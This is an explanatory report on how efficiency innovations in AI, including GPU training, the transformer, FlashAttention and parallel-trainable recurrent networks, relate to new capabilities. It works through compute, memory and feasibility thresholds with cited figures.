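# Efficiency innovations that unlocked new AI capabilities

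## Background: compute, memory and what counts as an efficiency gain

Efficiency innovations in artificial intelligence are changes to neural networks, or to the software that runs them, that give the same result with less computation, memory, time or money. Most do only that, but some came shortly before models managed tasks that no earlier model of their kind could do. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) described a faster way for a graphics chip to compute attention, the operation most language models use to relate each word of a text to the others, without changing the formula or the result. The abstract reports both speedups and "entirely new capabilities", including the first attention-based models to beat chance on Path-X, a test that asks whether a path connects two points in an image.

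In this report, a capability is a kind of task that a model can do at a useful level, at a cost someone will pay. The definition includes cost because a model that would need a thousand years of computing to finish a task cannot, in practice, do it. A speedup can therefore give a model a new capability while leaving every result unchanged, because it can bring the cost of a task down to what someone will pay. A further question is how much of the new ability comes from the speedup itself and how much from what people then did with it.

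### What a language model computes

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Other data can also be represented as tokens. In Path-X, for example, every pixel is a token. The model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine its predictions, and a large model has many billions of them. Training is the long computation that sets their values. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) divides the training of Anthropic's models into pretraining on raw text, followed by reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. The usual measure of pretraining is the loss, which shows how well the model compresses text; a lower loss is better.

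Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. A developer pays for a training run once and for inference at every use, so a method that makes one cheaper may not make the other cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, a 2023 paper on how falling costs spread AI, defines algorithmic efficiency by the compute needed to train or run a model at a given level of performance. It distinguishes algorithmic efficiency from the falling price of chips, which also makes AI cheaper but requires no new idea about neural networks.

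Nearly all language models today are transformers. A transformer is a stack of similar layers, each with two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network. For attention, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It scores each token's query against the keys of the other tokens, or only the earlier ones when it is generating text. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. This passes information between tokens. The feed-forward network then processes each token separately, using large matrix multiplications.

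The computation in the feed-forward network grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Attention compares pairs of tokens, so the time and memory it needs grow with the square of that number (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking LLM Advancement*). A text of 1,000 tokens has a million pairs, and a text of 100,000 tokens has ten billion.

A language model generates one token at a time, and each new token must attend to all the earlier ones. The key-value cache stores the keys and values of those earlier tokens so that the model does not have to recompute them, but the cache uses more memory as the text gets longer.

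### Arithmetic and memory traffic

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips such as Google's TPUs. The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. MLC's *What Makes a Kernel Fast* sets out the convention that an addition or a multiplication counts as one FLOP, and a multiplication fused with an addition counts as two.

A GPU's arithmetic units use data held in two kinds of memory. High-bandwidth memory is the larger. On the A100, the GPU Dao and colleagues used for their tests, it holds 40 to 80 gigabytes and delivers 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second. On-chip memory is about ten times as fast, at an estimated 19 terabytes a second, but much smaller. Each of the A100's 108 processing units has 192 kilobytes of it, for a total of about 20 megabytes. Every operation runs as a kernel, a small program that loads its inputs from high-bandwidth memory,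 computes, and writes its outputs back.

All this loading and writing can take longer than the arithmetic. Austin, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in their online textbook *How to Scale Your Model*, warn that a chip rated at 500 trillion operations a second can easily deliver only a tenth of that while it moves parameters around in memory. Their chapter *All About Rooflines* shows how to predict this by comparing two times. The arithmetic time is the number of FLOPs divided by the chip's arithmetic speed, and the memory time is the number of bytes moved divided by the memory's bandwidth. A chip can usually do both at once, so the longer time roughly sets the running time. An operation is compute-bound if the arithmetic time is longer and memory-bound if the memory time is longer.

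The boundary, measured in FLOPs per byte, depends on the chip. NVIDIA's H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs a second on 16-bit numbers and read 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second from its large memory. The ratio is close to 300, so an operation that does fewer FLOPs than that for each byte it moves leaves some of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Many operations do far fewer, such as the dot product of two long vectors (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results), which does half a FLOP per byte. Dao and colleagues classify most transformer steps other than the big matrix multiplications as memory-bound, including the attention step that turns scores into weights.

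Either arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth can limit matrix multiplication. Each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and requires two FLOPs per token, so the number of FLOPs per byte roughly equals the number of tokens the chip processes together. In training, the chip processes thousands of tokens together, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. A model writing an answer for a single user processes one token at a time, which is about one FLOP per byte. At that ratio, an H100 uses around a three-hundredth of its arithmetic capacity, and a chip with faster arithmetic but the same memory would be no quicker. Operators use more of this capacity by serving many users at once.

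### What training costs

A rule of thumb gives the cost of a training run:

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* explains where the 6 comes from. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOPs. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter, takes about 4 more. Inference has no backward pass, so producing a token requires about 2 FLOPs per parameter. The word "active" is needed because some models use only part of their parameters for any one token.

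Trinity Large, an open-weight model, is one of these. It has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. Its developers trained it on 17 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion, or about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, gives the same figure. One H100 running at its full rated speed would take more than 40 years to do that much computation. If every parameter had been active for each token, training would have required about 31 times as much compute.

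Developers cut the years to weeks by using thousands of chips. *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, a later chapter of the textbook by Austin and colleagues, works through an example in which 8,960 TPUs running at 40 percent of their rated speed complete a run of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs in about 44 days. If engineers could raise that to 80 percent, the run would take 22 days and use the same number of FLOPs. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

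The rule is rough, mainly because it leaves out the pairwise comparisons in attention, which involve no parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, ignored them because they typically came to less than 10 percent of the total. A fuller count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) is 12 to 20 percent higher than the rule's estimate for Meta's Llama 2 models at text lengths of 4,096 tokens. The gap widens with much longer texts, since they add more pairs to compare but no parameters.

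Reinforcement learning needs its own compute estimate because the model has to write the text it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts about 10 FLOPs per parameter per token: 2 for the forward pass that writes the token, 2 for a reference model's forward pass that scores it, and the usual 6 for learning.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers can measure an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the training compute the old method needs divided by the training compute the new method needs to reach the same performance. If the old method takes 10²² FLOPs to reach a certain loss and the new one takes 2.5 × 10²¹, the gain is 4. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) introduced the measure to assess improvements made after training, such as better prompting. The paper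 estimated the gain by finding cases where a smaller model with the improvement beat a larger model without it, then comparing the training compute of the two.

AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 3.1 teraflop/s-days to train. A teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations per second for a day. By 2019, a network called EfficientNet could match AlexNet's accuracy with 0.069 teraflop/s-days of training. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, report this as a 44-fold gain. They also show that the figure depends on the baseline. If AlexNet's training had stopped after 62 passes through the images, the gain would have been 30-fold, even with the same EfficientNet. The gain can also depend on the scale of the training run, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat it as a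 function of compute rather than a single number.

A developer can use a gain of 4 to train the same model with a quarter of the compute, or to train a better model with the same compute, one that would have needed four times as much by the old method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the second choice in terms of "effective compute", the actual compute multiplied by the gain. The innovation is the same in both cases, so whether it saves compute or improves the model depends on the developer's choice.

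The measure has two limitations, and both matter for FlashAttention. First, it assumes that the old method can reach the same performance with some quantifiable amount of compute. OpenAI acknowledged in its account of the AlexNet figures that when a capability first appears, a breakthrough may have cut the resources it needs from "totally infeasible" to "merely high", and that a comparison starting from AlexNet leaves out that earlier cut. Second, FLOPs don't measure time. In one of Dao and colleagues' measurements, FlashAttention did 13 percent more arithmetic than the standard program, which would make it slightly less efficient by FLOPs alone, but it finished in a third of the time because it moved an eighth as much data.

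### Three kinds of saving

According to Austin and colleagues, a computation is limited by the chip's arithmetic speed, its bandwidth for moving data, and its total memory. An efficiency innovation can reduce the number of operations, perform the same operations faster, or use less memory.

Using fewer operations lowers the FLOP count, and the compute-equivalent gain measures this directly. Running the same operations faster leaves the FLOP count unchanged but reduces time and cost. The speedup usually comes from arithmetic units spending less time idle, either because more work runs in parallel or because less data has to be moved.

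A computation that doesn't fit in memory cannot run, whereas a slow one only takes longer. *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* calls memory the only strict constraint on the minimum number of chips a training run needs. At two bytes each, the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model fill 140 gigabytes, more than the largest A100 can hold. Training needs much more memory than that, because it must also store corrections to each parameter and intermediate results. NVIDIA's *Reducing High-Bandwidth Memory Bottlenecks in JAX-Based LLM Training with Host Offloading* reports that training runs increasingly hit the memory limit before they use all of a GPU's computing capacity. Developers can divide a model among several chips, but the chips then need time to exchange data.

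The innovations that people credit with new capabilities save different resources. The transformer's main advantage over older recurrent networks was speed, because it processes all the tokens of a training text at once instead of in order. FlashAttention saves time and memory but does not reduce the FLOP count. Storing numbers with fewer bits also saves memory, and it saves time on chips that can calculate with the shorter numbers directly. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, which saves operations but requires more memory. Sanderson and colleagues single out this trade-off as awkward for any measure based on FLOPs. Trinity Large does the arithmetic of a 13-billion-parameter model, but all 400 billion of its parameters have to be stored where the chips can access them. At two bytes each, they take up 800 gigabytes, the entire memory of ten of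 the largest A100s.

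## How a constant-factor speedup can make the impossible practical

A constant-factor speedup divides the cost of a computation by the same number at every problem size. Textbook analysis of algorithms leaves such factors out, because for large enough problems the growth of the cost matters more. People who run computations can't leave them out, since they always work under some limit of memory, time or money. If a computation costs c, the speedup is s and the limit is B, the computation is usable when

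c / s ≤ B

A task reaches the feasibility threshold when its cost equals B, the most a user will pay for it. Speeding up the computation by a factor of s makes feasible only the tasks that used to cost between B and s × B, since cheaper tasks were already usable and more expensive ones stay out of reach. For example, if a law firm will pay up to $2 to have a model check a contract, a threefold speedup brings a check that costs $5 in computing down to $1.67, which is within the firm's limit. A $20 check would still cost $6.67, so the firm would go on checking contracts by hand.

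### Kinds of limit

Memory is the strictest limit, because a program that needs 81 gigabytes stops with an error on a chip that has 80. Faster arithmetic doesn't help, so here s has to be a reduction in memory use. This is why attention's memory use was a barrier to long texts.

Training time is more flexible, because a developer can in principle wait. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues argue in *The Longest Training Run* that a run shouldn't last longer than 14 to 15 months, because a rival who started later with better chips and algorithms would overtake it. In a simplified version of the argument, the useful computation that a budget buys per day grows at a continuous rate g, and the model must be ready on a fixed date. A run of length L has to start L earlier, with the chips and methods available then, so the useful computation it completes is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest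 at L = 1/g. A limit of 14 to 15 months corresponds to growth of about 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI has since lowered the estimate. A one-off speedup by a factor of s doesn't change 1/g, but it fits s times as much useful computation into the same months.

The practical limits on a trained model are how much users will pay for an answer and how long they will wait for it. Price matters most when the model reasons at length before answering. At 20 tokens a second, a 2,000-token answer takes 100 seconds, which is fine for a written report but too slow for a spoken conversation.

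A tenfold speedup also lets a research team run more experiments. With one machine, a team can try seven variants a year if each training run takes fifty days, and 73 if each takes five. OpenAI counts the extra experiments among the benefits of algorithmic efficiency and compares their effect on research to that of having more compute.

### How much further a speedup reaches

Many costs grow faster than the size of the problem. Let the cost be k × n^p, where n is the size, p the power and k a constant. The largest feasible n satisfies

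k × n^p / s = B, so n = (s × B / k)^(1/p)

Without the speedup, the largest n is (B / k)^(1/p), so the speedup increases the feasible size by a factor of s^(1/p).

When computation grows with the square of the input length, as it does in attention, a threefold speedup multiplies the feasible length by √3, or about 1.7. A limit of 10,000 tokens rises to about 17,000. Doubling the length requires a fourfold speedup, and increasing it tenfold requires a hundredfold speedup. *Growth rates*, a chapter of a university textbook on data structures, gives the example of a computer that becomes ten times as fast. In the same time, it can handle a problem ten times as large if running time grows linearly with problem size, but only 3.2 times as large if the growth is quadratic. If running time doubles with each added item, the largest feasible problem grows from 13 items to 16.

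Training compute grows roughly with the square of model size when a developer increases parameters and training tokens in proportion. A 40-fold speedup therefore lets the developer train a model about six times as large in the same time.

Because these returns are modest, a constant-factor speedup creates a new capability only if the task was already close to the limit or the value of the result jumps at some size. Reading a contract can meet both conditions. A model that can take in only 90 percent of a contract may miss a clause that cancels the rest, so reading the last tenth can add more value than reading the first nine tenths.

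### Neural networks on graphics cards, 2009–2012

Researchers had been training multilayer networks since the 1980s with backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to find how to adjust each weight. In the late 2000s they began to run this training on graphics cards sold for desktop computers. NVIDIA had released CUDA in 2007, which let programmers write general-purpose programs for its cards. Before that, they had to express a calculation as drawing operations.

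Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, worked with deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled data one layer at a time. The published examples they listed had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters, and they wanted 100 million. Spreading the training examples over many computers was difficult because the method adjusts the parameters after every few examples, and each adjustment depends on the one before. A graphics card can split the work within a single adjustment among its cores, and theirs had 240. They also kept all the parameters in the card's own memory. When they multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices without doing this, copying data to and from the card took 99.5 percent of the time.

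Their timings for one million training examples, on single layers of increasing size, were as follows.

| Parameters | Dual-core processor | Graphics card | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 13× |
| 4 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16× |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68× |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 73× |

The speedup grew with the network because larger matrices keep more of the graphics card busy. It was only about tenfold for networks built from many small patches, which use small matrices. Raina and colleagues wanted to train on tens of millions of examples, and they called the processor "impractical" for such work. For the largest network in the table, ten million examples took two weeks on the processor and about five hours on the card. Training time for a four-layer network with roughly 100 million parameters fell from several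 weeks to about a day. They measured only running times, so their results did not show whether the larger networks would be any better at recognising things.

*Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) showed that plain networks with many layers could recognize handwritten digits well if they were trained enough. Most researchers had moved on to more complicated methods because such networks seemed to train badly. On an ordinary processor, testing whether they just needed more training could take months. The best available trick for speeding up a test gave at most a factor of four, which Cireşan and colleagues judged "not enough". They used a graphics card instead, which made backpropagation 40 times faster.

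Their best network had 12 million weights and trained for 114.5 hours. It misread 35 of the 10,000 digits in MNIST, the standard test, for an error rate of 0.35 percent, compared with the previous record of 0.39 percent. At a fortieth of the speed, the training would have taken about six months, or about seven weeks with the fourfold trick. The speedup also let them train five networks of different sizes in a total of 15 days, which would have taken more than a year and a half on the processor.

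Four fewer errors in 10,000 is a slight gain in capability, but the speedup provided evidence that an old, simple algorithm worked if it ran for long enough. The algorithm also needed more data than MNIST's 60,000 training images, which were too few for 12 million weights. The program therefore distorted every image differently on each pass, so the network rarely trained on the same version twice. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reports a speedup of more than 50 times and describes another use for it, training several networks and combining their answers.

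AlexNet brought a much larger change. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes how it was trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, their entry's five best guesses left out the right label for 15.3 percent of the test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, but a single network had an error of 18.2 percent and would also have won.

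Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the network's size was limited mainly by the memory on the cards and the training time they were willing to tolerate. With 60 million parameters, it was too big to train on one 3-gigabyte card, so they put half of the neurons on each of two cards and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers. Its error was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a one-card network with about as many parameters but only half as many neurons in its first four layers. Training took five to six days. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, recounts how Krizhevsky kept adjusting and retraining the network for a year on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. He could have fit about 65 such runs into that year, but only six if each had taken ten times as long.

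Graphics cards were one of several factors. Krizhevsky and colleagues also used a simpler function for the neurons, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. A smaller test network using this function reached the same training error six times faster, and they say they could not have experimented with such large networks without it. They used some of the time saved for dropout, which switches off half of the neurons at random during training to discourage the network from memorising its examples. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps. The training photographs mattered at least as much. ImageNet, completed in 2009, was several orders of magnitude larger than earlier image collections. According to Hsu, a network that Cireşan and others trained on graphics cards had already won four image-recognition contests in 2011, but on smaller datasets, and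 computer-vision researchers had carried on as before.

### Whether the threshold is real

Some apparent thresholds come from how researchers score answers. Language models had seemed to gain certain abilities, such as adding long numbers, suddenly as they grew. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered a simple explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only when all L tokens are right, accuracy is about p^L. For a five-token answer, as p rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, accuracy goes from 0.2 percent to 3, 17 and 59 percent. On a test of 100 questions, the weakest model would probably score zero and appear to lack the ability.

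Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jump turned into a steady improvement, and with more test questions even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92 percent of the claimed jumps occurred under two all-or-nothing ways of scoring. The researchers added that language models might still have abilities that appear suddenly.

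Later work found some abrupt changes in performance that also appear on continuous measures. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared their test scores with their pretraining loss. On exam questions and mathematical word problems, every model stayed at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores rose gradually rather than jumping. The threshold remained when they measured the probability of the correct choice on the exam questions, which is a continuous measure. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained from different random starting points fall into separate clusters of good and bad performance, again on a continuous measure. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes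 sharp rises in the probability of the correct token while the overall loss falls smoothly. One hypothesis is that a model learns many small skills abruptly, and their sum looks smooth. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps.

The scoring argument matters less for feasibility than it first seems, because some uses require an entirely correct answer. Someone who needs correct sums gets little from a model that gets four digits out of five right. For these uses, a model can improve smoothly and still have little value until it gets the whole answer right.

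The same objection applies to budgets, because B depends on who is paying. A rich enough organisation can cross the threshold without any new technique. Google did something close to this in 2012. *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a blog post from the time, describes a project that spread one network over 16,000 processor cores and beat earlier results by a wide margin "just by throwing more computation at the problem". Cireşan and colleagues could likewise have left a processor running for six months.

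Memory limits and deadlines are nonetheless hard thresholds. A network that does not fit in a card's memory cannot be trained on that card, and a contest entry that finishes a month after the closing date scores nothing. Spending more money can move these thresholds, as Krizhevsky and colleagues did by adding a second card, but it does not remove them. The objection is right that a threshold's location depends on the hardware and the budget as much as on the technique.

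Budgets also grow and hardware improves, so a constant-factor speedup can be expressed as a head start. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3's training run, which took two weeks in 2020, would take less than two hours on Colossus, a supercomputer built by the AI company xAI. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that computing power per euro had been growing 100- to 1,000-fold per decade. At that rate, a 40-fold speedup equals five to eight years of progress, so a researcher who stayed with ordinary processors in 2010 would have had to wait until between 2015 and 2018 to train the same network in the same time for the same money.

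## The transformer: processing all positions of a text at once

The image networks of 2009–2012 kept a graphics card's cores busy, because a network can process every part of a photograph at the same time. The usual networks for text could not do this. They were recurrent, which means that they read one token at a time and kept a running summary, called the state, of what they had read. At token x_t, a recurrent network computes its new state from the old one:

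h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t)

The network learns the function f during training. The best-known recurrent network is the LSTM (long short-term memory), introduced in 1997. Its f includes gates that control how much of the old state to keep. LSTMs and similar networks were the leading models for translation and language modelling until 2017, when the transformer began to replace them.

### Why extra chips do not help a recurrent network

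A recurrent network computes its state at each token from its state at the previous token, so it must process a text of n tokens in n sequential steps. Even with more chips, step 500 cannot begin until step 499 has finished.

Extra chips can also divide the matrix multiplication inside each step, but the processing units then have to exchange results before the next step. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this exchange sends data through the GPU's slow high-bandwidth memory at every token. Another option is to process many texts side by side, although memory limits how many long texts fit. Even then the arithmetic units may sit idle. With 64 texts, each step puts only 64 tokens through the weights, while an H100 needs roughly 300 to stay busy if it has to reload the weights each time. A network that could process all 1,000 tokens of every text together would put 64,000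 through at once.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built such a network by removing recurrence and relying on attention alone. Each layer can compute the queries, keys and values of all tokens at once because the previous layer's output is already complete. One matrix multiplication then gives the scores for every pair of tokens, and a second combines the values. During training the whole text is available, so the model can predict every token in parallel. A mask sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, so each prediction uses only the tokens before it. The layers still run in order, but their number doesn't depend on the length of the text.

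Vaswani and colleagues compared the layer types as follows, where n is the number of tokens, d is the number of values that represent each token, k is the number of neighbouring tokens that a convolution combines, and r is the number of neighbours each token attends to in a restricted form of attention. The entries show how each quantity grows, ignoring constant factors.

| Layer type | Operations | Steps in order | Longest path between two tokens |
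|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n² × d | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | n × d² | n | n |
| Convolutional | k × n × d² | constant | log_k(n) |
| Restricted self-attention | r × n × d | constant | n / r |

Whether attention needs more arithmetic than recurrence depends on the number of tokens, n, and the size of the vector representing each token, d. The smaller of the two 2017 transformers used d = 512. For a 50-token sentence, the formulas give 1.3 million operations for attention and 13 million for recurrence, so attention saves arithmetic as well as time. For a 5,000-token document, attention needs about 13 billion operations and recurrence only 1.3 billion, but attention can still process all the positions at once.

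The last column describes an advantage other than speed. In a recurrent network, information from the first token must survive 999 updates to affect the state at token 1,000. Attention connects the two tokens directly, and this shorter path makes relationships between distant tokens easier to learn.

The parallelism applies to training and to reading a prompt, but not to writing text.

### The translation results

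Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on translation from English into German and French. The BLEU score measures how closely a translation's wording matches human translations, on a scale from 0 to 100. GNMT was Google's recurrent translation system, and ConvS2S was a convolutional translation system. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models.

| Model | BLEU, German | BLEU, French | Training FLOPs, German | Training FLOPs, French |
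|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.3 | 41.2 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer (base) | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer (big) | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The base model trained for 12 hours on one machine with eight GPUs, and the big model for three and a half days. In German, the base model beat the best earlier ensemble with about a twenty-third of the training compute. In French it fell short of its rivals, and only the big model set a record, with about a fiftieth of the compute of the best ensemble. (One passage of the paper gives the French score as 41.0, which would put it slightly below both ensembles.)

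Vaswani and colleagues calculated these FLOP figures by multiplying the training time by the number of GPUs and by an estimated speed for each type of GPU. If a recurrent model left half of its chips' capacity unused, its figure would include operations it never performed. The savings therefore combine less arithmetic with fuller use of the chips, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

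Vaswani and colleagues claimed parallelism as one of the main advantages of their design. They described their models as better in quality, "more parallelizable" and much quicker to train, and wrote that earlier speedups of recurrent networks had left the "fundamental constraint of sequential computation" in place. They also chose an attention formula that suited the hardware. Additive attention uses a small network to score each pair of tokens. Dot products need a similar amount of computation in theory but are much faster in practice because GPUs can use highly optimized code for matrix multiplication. Plain dot products did worse than additive attention when the lists of numbers being compared were long, so the researchers divided each score by the square root of the list's length.

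Attention and parallel processing both predate the transformer. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) describes recurrent models with attention that took 7 to 10 days to train on the same amount of German data as the transformer, though on older hardware. ConvS2S processed all positions in parallel and beat GNMT at German translation with less than half the compute.

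### Was it parallelism or attention?

Sanderson and colleagues call parallelism the key benefit of the transformer. If they are right, recurrent networks should also do well at large scale when trained in parallel, which researchers have since found two ways to do.

The first is to make the update linear. Suppose the state is a single number and the update is h_t = a_t × h_(t−1) + b_t, where a_t and b_t depend only on the current token. Two updates in a row then merge into one of the same form:

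h_2 = (a_2 × a_1) × h_0 + (a_2 × b_1 + b_2)

A chip can merge all neighbouring pairs of updates at once, then pairs of those pairs, and so on. This method, called a parallel scan, computes the states of a 1,024-token text in 10 rounds instead of 1,024 steps. An LSTM's updates can't be merged this way because the old state passes through a nonlinear function at every step. Mamba, a widely used design, and several later recurrent networks are fast because their updates are linear.

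One of these is xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared a version that can be trained in parallel with transformers in 672 training runs. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters, and the largest runs used 8.5 × 10²² FLOPs. At equal compute, xLSTM reached a lower loss throughout the range. Beck and colleagues suggest that this is because its recurrent layers need less compute than attention, which leaves more for a larger model. They counted all of attention's operations, while the usual rule of thumb for training compute does not. Some of the researchers are affiliated with the company that develops xLSTM. Their transformers followed the design of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, so a newer baseline might narrow the gap.

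The second way keeps the nonlinear update. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025), a project at Apple, treats the n updates of a text as n equations whose unknowns are the n states. The program starts with a guess for all the states and applies Newton's method, which replaces each nonlinear equation with a linear approximation around the current guess. The corrections to the guess then follow a linear recurrence, which a parallel scan can solve. The program updates the guess and repeats. In theory this could take as many rounds as there are tokens, and the method would then save no time, but three rounds were enough for the networks tested. The method ran up to 665 times as fast as a simple step-by-step program.

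With it they trained adapted versions of the LSTM and the related but simpler GRU at about 7 billion parameters. The table gives their perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Model, about 7 billion parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 8.62 |
| ParaLSTM | 9.16 |
| ParaGRU | 9.19 |
| Transformer | 9.55 |

These results support the claim about parallelism. Recurrent networks of a kind that most researchers had abandoned did slightly better than a transformer of the same size once training speed no longer limited them. However, all four models scored between 23 and 27 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25 percent, so the comparison is weak evidence about models good enough to use. The networks also differ from the LSTM of 1997. To keep the calculation manageable, Danieli and colleagues made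 each number in the state depend only on its own past value and left the mixing of those numbers to other layers. Mishra and colleagues object that this greatly reduces what the network can compute. They add that nobody knows in advance how many Newton rounds a new design will need, and that running the steps in order may be more efficient.

Older experiments suggest that speed was not the LSTM's only problem. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs and transformers with equal numbers of parameters, trained on the same data with a context of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. Training speed cannot explain this gap, because the comparison does not take training time into account. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) had similarly found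 that LSTMs predicted almost as well from only the last 200 tokens as from the full preceding text. Gundlach and colleagues compare the two architectures in FLOPs and also find that the transformer's advantage grows with scale.

The likely cause is the size of the state. An LSTM must compress everything it has read into a fixed-length list of numbers, while a transformer can look up any earlier token in its key-value cache. Mishra and colleagues tested this by giving nonlinear networks a table of numbers as their state instead of a list, which improved language modelling. Without the larger state, these networks scored about 20 points below Mamba-2 on tests of retrieving information from a text. Mamba and xLSTM also use such tables, so better memory contributed to their success along with parallel training.

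Even the larger states have a fixed capacity. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) concludes that a model still needs attention to recall anything from more than a few hundred tokens back, because linear recurrent layers learn to do this far more slowly. A model needs this kind of recall to connect a clause on page 30 of a contract with a definition on page 2.

Many recent models therefore mix the two. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter transformer, with linear recurrent layers. The replaced layers could attend only to the last 4,096 tokens. The hybrid reached the same MMLU score as the original with 49 percent fewer training tokens. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, it scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for the original when both used the same method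 for extending the context. Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, two large Chinese models, also combine attention with recurrent layers.

The claim that parallelism mattered more than attention is thus roughly right for most of a model's layers, where a recurrent layer that trains in parallel can replace attention and may do better. The claim is wrong for exact recall over long distances, because no recurrent design has yet matched attention at that task. In 2017, only the transformer offered both parallel training and exact long-distance recall.

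### What a fixed number of layers cannot compute

Some tasks are serial by nature. Suppose a text lists a long series of swaps among five objects, and the model has to say where each object ends up. The obvious method goes through the list in order. A parallel scan could merge the swaps in pairs instead, but a longer list would still take more rounds. A transformer has the same number of layers for every input, so a long enough list will need more rounds than its layers can carry out.

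*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) turns this intuition into a theorem about circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates from input to output. The paper proves that a constant-depth circuit with gates that count their inputs can do anything a transformer can do in one pass, provided the precision of the transformer's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. The set of problems that such circuits can solve is called TC⁰. Most complexity theorists believe, though no one has proved, that TC⁰ excludes the swapping task, solving systems of linear equations and many other problems that an ordinary program handles easily. If they are right, no transformer within this precision limit can solve these problems in one pass for inputs of every length.

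The theorem concerns exact answers on long inputs. A transformer with dozens of layers may handle 20 swaps correctly, and the theorem doesn't establish the length at which it will begin to fail. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, which they call the parallelism tradeoff. They acknowledge that the limits might even help learning by narrowing the range of possible solutions.

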